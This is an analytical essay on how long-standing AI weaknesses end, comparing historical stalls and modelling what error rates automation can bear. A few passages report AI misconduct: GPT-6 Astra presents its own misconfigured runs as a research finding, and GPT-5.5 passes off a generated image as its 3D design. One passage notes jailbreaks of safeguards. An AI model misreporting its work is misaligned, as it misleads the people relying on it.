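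A new method can therefore nearly reset the odds, and the number of distinct approaches developers have tried matters more than the number of years. For hallucination, changing the tests that reward guessing remains largely untried. Wu also finds that the best strategy sometimes involves returning to abandoned approaches. An idea that failed on a hard problem may only have needed more work.

### Old problems that few people tried

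A problem can also stay unsolved for a long time because it has received little attention. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems attracted little interest and were solved with modest effort once people or AI systems tried them. Adamczewski thinks most of the number-sequence conjectures had also received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia entry on the sequence listed no links or references.

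Some problems listed as open had already been settled. In December 2025, two young enthusiasts thought they had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 333, until someone found that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Complaints about AI can go out of date in the same way if people repeat them without testing newer models.

### Lists that keep the survivors

Today's lists of AI weaknesses are a poor guide to how quickly weaknesses get fixed. In the two-type example, developers fix 71 out of 100 within four years, so a list made in the fifth year includes only the other 29. If 100 new weaknesses appeared every year for many decades, about 80% of those on a current list would be hard, although only 30% of new ones are. A forecaster can avoid this bias by following every item on an old list, including those that people no longer mention.

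New entries also make lists look more stable than they are. While mathematicians and AI systems resolved 177 Erdős problems, Bloom's database grew by 229 problems, and the number unresolved rose only from 640 to 645.

Software faults follow a similar pattern. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied problems that users reported with open models. For the original version of Alibaba's Qwen, 60% of the reports were about crashes and 21% were about wrong behavior. For Qwen2.5, the share about wrong behavior rose to 40%, almost as high as the share about crashes. Reports about Meta's Llama fell by 68% from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Users may keep complaining that a model is unreliable long after developers have fixed the faults behind the first complaints.

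### Tests that follow the failures

Researchers build tests from what current models get wrong and retire them once models do well. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that the best accuracy rose from 6% in 2021 to 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from about 34% to 97% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models score low again when researchers replace these tests with harder ones.

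The choice of questions can also hide progress while a test is still in use. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that if a model improves only at difficulty levels the test leaves out, its score may barely change. A test with only very easy and very hard questions could show a stall while models were learning to solve the problems in between.

Rabanser and colleagues ran old and new models on the same tasks, so harder tests can't explain why agents in their study barely improved at telling their successes from their failures. Using the same tasks doesn't guard against a poor choice of questions, though.

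## Long stalls in AI history and how they ended

AI researchers have been stuck before. Work on speech recognition, protein structure prediction and Go lasted decades and was slow for long periods, but then systems caught up with people or laboratory experiments within a few years. AI systems have since caught up even faster in mathematics and on a set of abstract puzzles. Self-driving cars arrived slowly and long after their makers had promised them. Robots are still clumsy, and people can still design inputs that fool AI systems.

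### Speech recognition

From the 1990s, the main test of speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers. Researchers score systems by word error rate, roughly the share of words they get wrong. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. The US defense research agency DARPA paid for data and contests, and IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and several universities worked on the problem.

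Until about 2010, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, the best systems described each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves. Deep neural networks, which learn their own description from data, could replace that part alone, so decades of earlier engineering remained useful. At first the networks mainly helped laboratories with much simpler systems catch up, reaching error rates of 12% to 14%. By 2015, IBM had reached 8.0% by combining several kinds of network with about 2,000 hours of recordings and better models of word order. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) then reported 5.8% for a Microsoft system, against 5.9% for professional transcribers.

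The gain looks less sudden over the whole period. Between 2000 and 2004, the error rate fell by about 6% a year. At that pace, it would have reached 7.9% in 2015, almost exactly matching IBM's figure. Deep networks may therefore have mostly made up for the slow years before them, though the comparison is rough because the 2004 result came from a different evaluation. Only the last drop, from 8.0% to 5.8% in under two years, was clearly faster than the old trend.

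Microsoft's claim to have matched people also depended on the human error rate used for comparison. Researchers had long cited a rate of 4%, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". IBM researchers then ran their own test of human transcription and concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that no system had yet matched people on Switchboard, and that parity on calls between friends and family was "a distant dream". Microsoft's error rate on those calls was 11.0%, almost twice its rate on Switchboard. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argued that the technology still worked only for some people, most of the time.

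Speech recognition products were useful before they matched human accuracy. In the late 1990s, people were dictating to computers with programs such as Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It took 15 years to develop, and its makers concentrated on getting acceptable accuracy from an ordinary desktop computer.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which biologists want to predict from the order of the molecules. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years against unpublished structures. Its main score is the percentage of positions that a prediction gets nearly right, averaged over four thresholds for "nearly right". A score of about 20 means the prediction is largely random, 50 means it has the right overall shape, and above 95 means it is as accurate as an experiment.

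Lupas, Pereira and colleagues report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that progress largely stopped between the contests of 2002 and 2016, although governments had spent billions of dollars on the field. The best scores on hard targets then rose from around 40 to over 60 in 2018. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets. Even on the hardest targets, it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions scored below 60.

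The work that ended the stall in protein structure prediction had begun much earlier. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape. Researchers had tried to use this since the first contests, but they couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect links until better statistical methods appeared around 2010. In 2017, deep networks learned to extract contacts from fewer related proteins and to estimate distances as well. AlphaFold2 then used a single network trained on the whole process, from sequence to structure. A forecaster who watched only the contest scores would have missed the progress of 2010 to 2016, because contact prediction improved before the predicted structures did.

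Biologists could use the result immediately. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost a decade to work out one protein's structure from their X-ray data, and AlphaFold2's prediction let them solve it easily. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions for groups of proteins improved hugely in the next contest, in 2022. But predictions for RNA, a related type of molecule, were still poor in 2024 unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better on RNA than older methods. The most likely reason is that scientists have determined far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins, so networks have less to learn from.

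### Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and the first superhuman one to 2017. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top.

*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains why the approach that worked for chess failed in Go. A chess program searches many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, partly by counting pieces. Go offers about 250 possible moves each turn, against about 40 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring a position. Around 2005, programmers began writing programs that instead played thousands of random games from each position and chose moves that tended to win. Play improved rapidly at first, then more slowly. In 2014, one of the best programs could beat a top professional only with a head start of four stones.

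AlphaGo supplied a way to score positions, which earlier Go programs had lacked. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how one network was trained to suggest moves and another to judge positions, using expert games and games the program played against itself. In October 2015, 15 months after Schaeffer and colleagues described the slowdown, AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. It also won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. *Learning to Play* (2026) finds a clear step in playing strength with each method: programs using hand-written rules reached medium amateur level, those using random games reached strong amateur level, and those combining neural networks with search were superhuman.

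More powerful hardware helped too. Programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips less than a year later. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), AlphaGo had roughly 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and each was about 100 times better. But hardware was only part of the explanation, because AlphaGo's networks could match the older Go programs without looking ahead.

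### Mathematics and abstract puzzles

Language models were bad at mathematics for only a few years after developers began working on it seriously. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize.

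Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level questions, show some of the steps in between. The best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain the early gains, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

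Not long before the Millennium Prize result, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that long tasks were the biggest obstacle to good mathematical research by AI, as they were to automating anything else. No model could do work that takes a person six months. OpenAI partly got around this obstacle by using many agents. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 had worked on the problem. Over 88 hours, that comes to about 100 years of agent time. A computer could check the finished proof, so most of the agents could fail without spoiling the result.

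The abstract puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests begun in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Progress on the first version stalled for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, before a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% that December. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-2 was hard for about 18 months, which is too short to call a stall. Early scores on it were low because it was a new test, introduced after models had begun to solve the first.

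### Self-driving cars

In 2004, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered about seven miles. The next year, five completed a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk said he expected a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020.

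Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after the successful desert race. The wait ended gradually, not through a single advance, as Waymo added one city at a time. It gave about 4 million paid rides in 2024 and 14 million in 2025. General Motors put more than $10 billion into a rival service, Cruise, but stopped funding it in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

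Rare failures make self-driving cars slow to perfect and test. American roads see about one death per 80 million miles. By the statistical rule used in tests of AI agents, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 11 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. Developers also drive billions of miles in simulation, but simulators are poor at producing situations that nobody thought to include. Cotra and Narayanan treat self-driving cars as typical of products that have to fail in real use before developers can learn from the failures.

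### Robot hands

In 2019, OpenAI taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by training it entirely in simulation with randomly varied physics. The hand solved the cube about 60% of the time when it needed 15 turns and 20% when it needed 26. If each turn had the same chance of success, the 20% figure would mean that about 94% of turns went right, which is impressive for a robot but too unreliable for a long task.

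OpenAI closed its robotics team by 2021 and moved its staff to fields with more data. The internet is full of text and pictures but has no comparable record of what hands feel when they pick up an egg or fold a shirt. Companies have since paid people to steer robot arms remotely so that models can learn from the recordings. Robots pick goods in some warehouses, but robotics has had no advance that let researchers call its basic problem solved, as AlphaFold2 did for protein structure prediction.

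### Inputs designed to deceive

Researchers showed in 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Thousands of papers on these adversarial inputs followed, many proposing defenses that other researchers soon broke. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defenses and broke six completely and one partially.

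A program that is superhuman on average can still have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any person, and in 2022 their program began winning almost every game by leading KataGo into blunders. An amateur player then used the same strategy to win 14 of 15 games.

Language models have similar trouble with requests worded to get around their safeguards. AISI said in late 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. For one type of misuse, though, this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Attacks are becoming harder, but nobody knows how to rule them out.

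### How common jumps are

Five of these eight stalls ended quickly, but we can't infer from them how often stalls end that way, because people remember AlphaGo and forget the problems on which no one made progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) addresses the question more generally, using the history of technology. It measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the old pace, minus the number it actually took. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

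Of 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps came from only ten events, such as the first nuclear weapons and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The researchers treat 32% as a loose upper limit because they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. This kind of selection can greatly inflate a rate. Suppose 20 trends in 1,000 contain a large jump. If 12 of those 20 are famous enough to be listed, along with 26 of the other 980, the rate on the list will be 32% when the true rate is 2%.

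A related problem, described in a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, is that a broad category such as robotics counts as having jumped if any one technology in it did. The rate of jumps is therefore higher for categories than for single technologies.

Although its selection of trends favored finding jumps, the study found large, robust ones at a rate of only about 0.001 per trend per year, or a 1% chance per decade. Jumps look much more common when counted per new record, since 1.4% of records were such jumps. If developers set ten records a year on an AI test and each had that chance, the test would have a 13% chance of a large jump every year. A forecaster must therefore choose whether to count years or records, just as they must choose how to measure the age of a weakness.

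Two famous episodes in AI didn't qualify even as moderate jumps, which AI Impacts defines as 10 to 100 years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though the trend covered only two years. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no jump of ten years or more.

The method also works poorly for stalls. When progress has almost stopped, as it had in protein structure, the old pace is close to zero and almost any gain counts as decades of progress. On a test whose scores are already rising fast, a large jump may be impossible because no score can exceed 100%. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes abilities that start from nothing, since every measure that begins at zero must leave it at some point, while jumps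 in an established trend seem to be quite rare. That low base rate of jumps is a weaker guide to lasting learning on the job, which is closer to starting from nothing, than to unreliability and hallucination, which have established trends.

### From a better score to automated work

A jump on one measure may not show up on another. Penicillin was a great advance in treating syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump worth even ten years of progress in reducing American deaths from the disease. Nuclear weapons were a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but may not have been a jump in cost-effectiveness.

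AI scores can depend heavily on how the test is run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the ARC-AGI series. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), the model needed software adapted to it to do so well, and scored 62.7% on the setup that ARC-AGI's organizers use for every company's models. An employer who doesn't build such an adapter should expect something closer to the lower figure.

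AI can also score highly without removing the main bottleneck. After models had won olympiad gold, Litt doubted that they raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, since they mostly helped with finding papers and writing code. Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier but solved only five of the 68 significant Erdős problems in Epoch AI's other test. Patel quotes Ord as observing that there is little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. The stall ended quickly for proofs, which are verifiable tasks, but AI's progress is much harder to see in choosing what to prove, which is a judgment task.

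How soon a technical advance affects work depends largely on how it fits into existing work. Biologists could use AlphaFold2's predictions in work they were already doing and check them against their own data. A taxi company saves a driver's wages only when a self-driving car can do the driver's whole job. Cotra also distinguishes the first place where AI has explosive effects from the last job it takes over, which will depend on the most cautious employers in fields such as medicine and law. AI could transform one kind of work years before national employment figures change much.

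### What separates the fast endings from the slow ones

Effort doesn't separate the two groups, since few problems in AI have attracted as much money as self-driving cars. The table compares three other features.

| Problem | Quick check of results | Cheap practice | What was or is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Yes, against transcripts | Yes, on recordings | A better description of speech sounds |
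| Protein structure | Yes, against known structures | Yes, on known structures | A way to infer shape from related proteins |
| Go | Yes, by who wins | Yes, by self-play | A way to judge positions |
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs and numerical answers | Yes | Training in reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | Yes | Training in reasoning |
| Self-driving cars | Only for common failures | Partly, in simulation | Good responses to many rare situations |
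| Robot hands | Yes, for simple tasks | Partly, in simulation | Data on touch and on varied objects |
| Adversarial inputs | Yes for one attack, no for all possible attacks | Yes | Protection from attacks nobody has tried |

In all five stalls that ended quickly, results were easy to check and practice was easy to get, and one or two methods account for most of each gain. Failures during development also did no harm. A Go program can lose a million games against itself overnight, whereas one bad accident helped end the self-driving car company Cruise.

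Chess programs improved gradually, even though it was easy for them to practice and to check their results. Programmers had a workable way to search and score positions from early on, so they could improve it year after year as computers got faster. Schaeffer and colleagues' chart shows chess programs climbing over about 30 years, from an average club player's level in 1967 to the top human's in 1997. Go programs, by contrast, lacked a workable way to score positions. A stall seems to end suddenly only when conditions for learning are good and a single method can supply the missing part.

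Adversarial inputs are a more awkward case, since researchers can generate millions of attacks and see immediately whether they work. Defending against them is hard because the standard of success is so strict. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol and still counted as a triumph, but a defense has to withstand an opponent who searches for the one input that defeats it. Driving is somewhere in between, because no opponent is searching for the car's weaknesses, but a taxi that handles 99% of trips safely is still unusable.

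AlphaFold2 benefited from a tolerant standard too, and from reliable estimates of its own accuracy, which AI agents mostly lack. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, prediction methods can reliably estimate how accurate each part of a predicted structure is. Biologists can therefore ignore the doubtful parts, so a wrong prediction does little harm if it is marked as doubtful.

Eight well-known cases can't establish a rule, especially when their outcomes were known before anyone listed the features. The features are more useful for identifying which past cases an unsolved weakness resembles.

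### Where long tasks and hallucination fit

AI agents' unreliability on long tasks resembles the stall in computer Go for some kinds of work and the stall in self-driving for others. A coding agent can practice on a copy of the software and discard failed attempts. An agent that negotiates with suppliers gets slow, ambiguous feedback, can do real damage while it learns, and meets situations its developers didn't anticipate. Dependable coding agents will therefore probably arrive well before dependable negotiators, even if both use the same model.

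If rare situations cause an agent's errors, it should fail the same unfamiliar tasks repeatedly. GPT-5.5's failures on the simulated banking tasks did cluster this way, but GPT-5.5 Pro's failures on tax questions were spread almost evenly. The tax agent had the necessary ability but didn't apply it every time. A general method for catching slips might fix many such errors at once, while the banking failures may need many separate fixes.

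Hallucination looks more like the fast group when the facts are easy to look up. Developers can generate questions with known answers and train a model on them without harming anyone. Consistent with this, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's tests fell steeply over the past year. Software can also check whether a court case exists before a lawyer cites it. But checking whether the case supports the lawyer's argument is much harder, and experts may disagree. Invented citations could therefore become very rare within a few years, while models continue to misread real cases.

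## How much error the automation of a job can bear

A misread court case can lose a client the lawsuit, while a misread restaurant review spoils one evening at worst. Whether hallucination or unreliability blocks automation therefore depends on the work as well as the model. The main considerations are how much harm a mistake does, how easily someone can catch it, and how often people make mistakes in the same work.

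### The price of a mistake

Suppose a company pays $20 to have a person handle a case and $1 to have an AI do it, and each uncaught mistake costs $500. Suppose also, for now, that the person makes no mistakes. If the AI makes an uncaught mistake in a share *e* of cases, a case it handles costs 1 + 500*e* dollars on average, so the AI is cheaper as long as *e* is below 19/500, or 3.8%.

The company could also pay someone $8 to check each case. If the check catches 90% of errors, only a tenth of them do damage, and a case costs 9 + 50*e* dollars. The AI then saves money as long as its error rate is below 22%. This assumes the $8 also covers correcting the errors. If each caught error requires redoing the case by hand for $20, the limit falls to about 16%.

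Checking the AI's work costs more than the errors it prevents when the AI gets fewer than about 1.8% of cases wrong. All these limits shrink in proportion as errors become more expensive.

| Cost of an undetected error | Unchecked AI pays below | Checking saves money above | Checked AI pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 22% |
| $5,000 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 2.2% |
| $50,000 | 0.038% | 0.018% | 0.22% |

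An AI that gets 1% of cases wrong can work alone when an error costs $500, needs a checker when an error costs $5,000, and isn't worth using when an error costs $50,000. Cutting its error rate to 0.3% would change none of this. At 0.1%, it could work alone when an error costs $5,000 and with a checker when an error costs $50,000. Someone who looked only at employment could easily conclude that the AI had stopped improving while its error rate fell from 1% to 0.3%.

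The limit depends heavily on what share of errors the check catches. If it catches only half, the limit for $500 errors falls from 22% to 4.4%, barely above the limit with no check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at watching an automated system for rare faults, and that they gradually lose the skills they need to step in. Checkers may therefore miss a larger share of errors as AI improves. Agents' confidence is also a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong, so a company can't save much by checking only the answers an agent is unsure of.

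### When people make mistakes too

Employers compare AI with their staff, who also make mistakes. If staff get 2% of cases wrong and each error costs $500, unchecked AI saves money up to an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 3.8% if staff made no errors.

Human error matters far more when mistakes are expensive. At $50,000 each, a 2% error rate would cost an average of $1,000 a case, so the company would already be checking its employees' work. With the $8 check, a case done by a person costs $128 on average, including $100 for errors the check misses. AI with the same check is cheaper if it gets fewer than 2.38% of cases wrong before the check, which is about eleven times the 0.22% limit calculated without human error.

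When mistakes would do great damage, the saving in wages hardly matters, and the AI has to be about as accurate as the person it replaces, but no more accurate. High stakes alone are therefore a weak reason to expect people to keep a job.

An AI and a person with the same error rate can still cause different amounts of harm. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, while a model that misreads a clause may misread it in every contract that contains it. Many employers also don't know how often their staff make mistakes, so they may hold AI to a stricter standard than their staff meet.

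### One weak part

The cost model treats each case as a single piece of work. Most jobs combine many tasks, and in some of them one failure ruins everything else. In 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 theory of production after it. In Kremer's model, a product's value *y* is its greatest possible value *V* multiplied by the quality *q* of each task, from 0 to 1:

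*y* = *V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Suppose a report would be worth $100 if all ten of its tasks went perfectly. If one person does every task at a quality of 0.95, the report is worth about $60. If AI does nine of the tasks at 0.99, and the person spends all their time on the tenth and also reaches 0.99, the report is worth about $90. Giving the tenth task to an AI that manages only 0.80 would then lower the value to $73, a loss of $17. Giving that task to the same AI at the start, with the person doing the other nine at 0.95, would have cost less than $10. So a weakness in one task can become more expensive as AI gets better at the rest.

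In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's model to AI. They show that when machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest, so pay may rise while the job is only partly automated. Companies may also do best to automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb argue that common estimates of a job's exposure to AI overstate job losses because they simply add up the tasks that AI could do.

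Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has studied similar bottlenecks in research. In his work, the benefit of AI depends on both the share of tasks it can do and how productive it is at them. If AI does half of a job ten times as fast as people, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Raising the AI's speed to a hundred times that of people increases this only to 1.98, while extending the AI to three quarters of the job at the original speed increases it to 3.1. In this example, fixing a weakness that keeps AI out of a quarter of the job would help more than any speedup of the half it already does.

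Some work can bear much more error. If a shop has AI write 1,000 product descriptions and ten are wrong, it loses just those ten. An advertising agency may need only the best of many attempts. If an AI writes a good slogan one time in five, ten attempts will produce at least one good slogan 89% of the time, and the agency can throw away the rest, provided someone there can recognize a good slogan.

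### Twelve reviews and a few missing files

A weakness can also rule out full automation while leaving people very little to do. According to One Useful Thing, the project that redid twelve Cochrane medical reviews in two days used GPT-4.1 to screen more than 146,000 citations, read the papers, extract the data and run the statistics. People still had to obtain supplementary files and unpublished data, the lack of which caused under 1% of the errors. If an expert had spent a full week per review obtaining them, the human labor would have fallen from twelve years to twelve weeks, or by about 98%.

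Cutting the labor per review to a fiftieth would threaten most people who write reviews for a living, because demand for reviews would have to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number employed.

The team was lucky that a missing file is easy to notice. If the system had instead misread 1% of the studies without any warning, someone would have had to reread them all to find the mistakes. The amount of work a weakness leaves for people may depend less on how often it causes errors than on whether people know where to look for them.

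### Epoch AI's own work

Some of the failures in Epoch AI's tests were hard to see. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, without human help.

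Reviewers scored the work against a list of requirements, and 100% would have meant that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. In November, Hong tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four other models. None of the six met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

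The October failures that Hong and colleagues describe were largely failures of judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to communicate well. The false finding could do more harm than the chart, because it could misdirect months of research, while a colleague can reject a bad chart in seconds.

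A score of 65% is also further from finished work than it sounds. If a report has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. In practice, the chance probably varies between requirements. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the harder ones. For example, the models can propose promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

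Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their set of tasks because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. That success rate is probably high enough because a failed chart is easy to spot. Removing tasks that models have mastered also lowers the average score, so the score could stay flat in later rounds even as models automate more of the job.

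The test is strict because it gives models a single attempt, while new employees can ask questions and revise their drafts. Another employer might also accept rougher work. But the eleven tasks are a small part of what a research group does, and passing all of them would not show that a model could decide which tasks were worth doing.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* covers a wider range of work. According to Epoch AI, it includes 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost about $583. In the latest results from the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5 matched or beat the professional's work on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

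Even a success rate that low could be useful if attempts were cheap. A client could let the AI try every project and hire a professional whenever it failed. If failed attempts are worthless, this saves money as long as an attempt and its inspection together cost less than 15.8% of $583, or about $92. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, so a client who spent the full budget would lose money before inspecting anything. If an attempt cost $15, the client could spend up to $77 on inspection and still break even. If prices fall, clients could therefore start using AI for work at which it usually fails.

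However, inspection may need a person. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, adjusted it to match people's overall verdict on older AI models, and then tested it on newer ones. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every acceptable project, about 65% of the projects it approved would have been unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from its own crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and using such software is one of the things agents do worst.

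The testers had a second AI agent inspect each result as a demanding client would and send it back for revision, which improved the final products. An AI critic can catch mistakes worth fixing even if it is too lenient to decide whether work is ready to deliver.

The models' success rates on the index also didn't fall as projects got longer, which is a reason to doubt that unreliability over long tasks is the main obstacle to this work. The models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. If missing skills cause most of the failures, an agent could become much more reliable over long tasks and still fail most projects. It could also learn one missing skill and suddenly succeed at a whole category of projects.

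High scores wouldn't show that AI can automate whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and two similar tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer also has to find clients, work out what they want, and deal with them when they change their minds.

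### Call centers

Customer service should be easier to automate. Many calls are short and routine, most mistakes cost little, and an AI can transfer difficult callers to a person. If a call costs $5 with a person and 10 cents with an AI, and a wrong answer costs the company $20 in repeat calls and lost goodwill, AI is cheaper at any error rate below 24.5%. These jobs could therefore be automated even if AI hallucinated too often for a law firm to use it.

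Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found in October 2026 that global call-center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62, and the latest drop was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-center employment had kept pace with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then, other white-collar work there has continued to grow while call-center employment has stalled or declined. A general slump in office work is therefore an unlikely explanation, although companies may also have cut call-center jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

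A fall of 5.3% is modest for work that seems so suitable for automation, but AI could still be handling a large share of calls. If AI took over 30% of calls while the number of calls grew by 35%, employment would fall by only 5.5%. Managers expect larger savings. The head of TaskUs, which runs outsourced customer service, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%, though that forecast comes from someone with a business to promote. Rare but expensive calls may also slow the change.

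Outsourcing employment is still rising in the Philippines. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry at about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue in 2025. This may be partly because AI makes it easier to move work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that better translation lets companies trade labor across borders more easily, much as an early AI translation feature on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. Others quoted in the Fortune article think AI's weaknesses will keep the industry going.

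If companies hire in Manila because AI can't handle the calls, more reliable AI would threaten those jobs, but if they hire there because AI helps Filipino staff serve more foreign customers, better AI could create more jobs for a while. Revelio Labs found that the global decline began in high-income countries, which could mean that companies moved work abroad or that they automated the jobs of their most expensive staff first.

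Workers can end up worse off long before a job disappears. Revelio Labs found that when call-center workers in the middle-income countries changed jobs, half went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

### Ways around unreliability

Employers can work around a weakness before developers fix it, for example by having several models do the same work. Suppose each of the earlier cases in which an undetected error costs $500 is a yes-or-no decision, and AI gets 10% of them wrong, which is far too many for it to work alone. The company has three models decide every case and sends those on which they disagree to a person, who always gets them right. If the models' errors are independent, 27% of cases go to the person, and all three models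 agree on the wrong answer in only one case in 1,000. The average cost is about $8.90 per case, less than half the cost of having a person decide every case.

But models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. If half of each model's errors fall on cases that all three get wrong, the average cost rises to about $31, and the company would spend less by employing a person to do all the work. A second model is most useful as a check when it fails for different reasons from the first.

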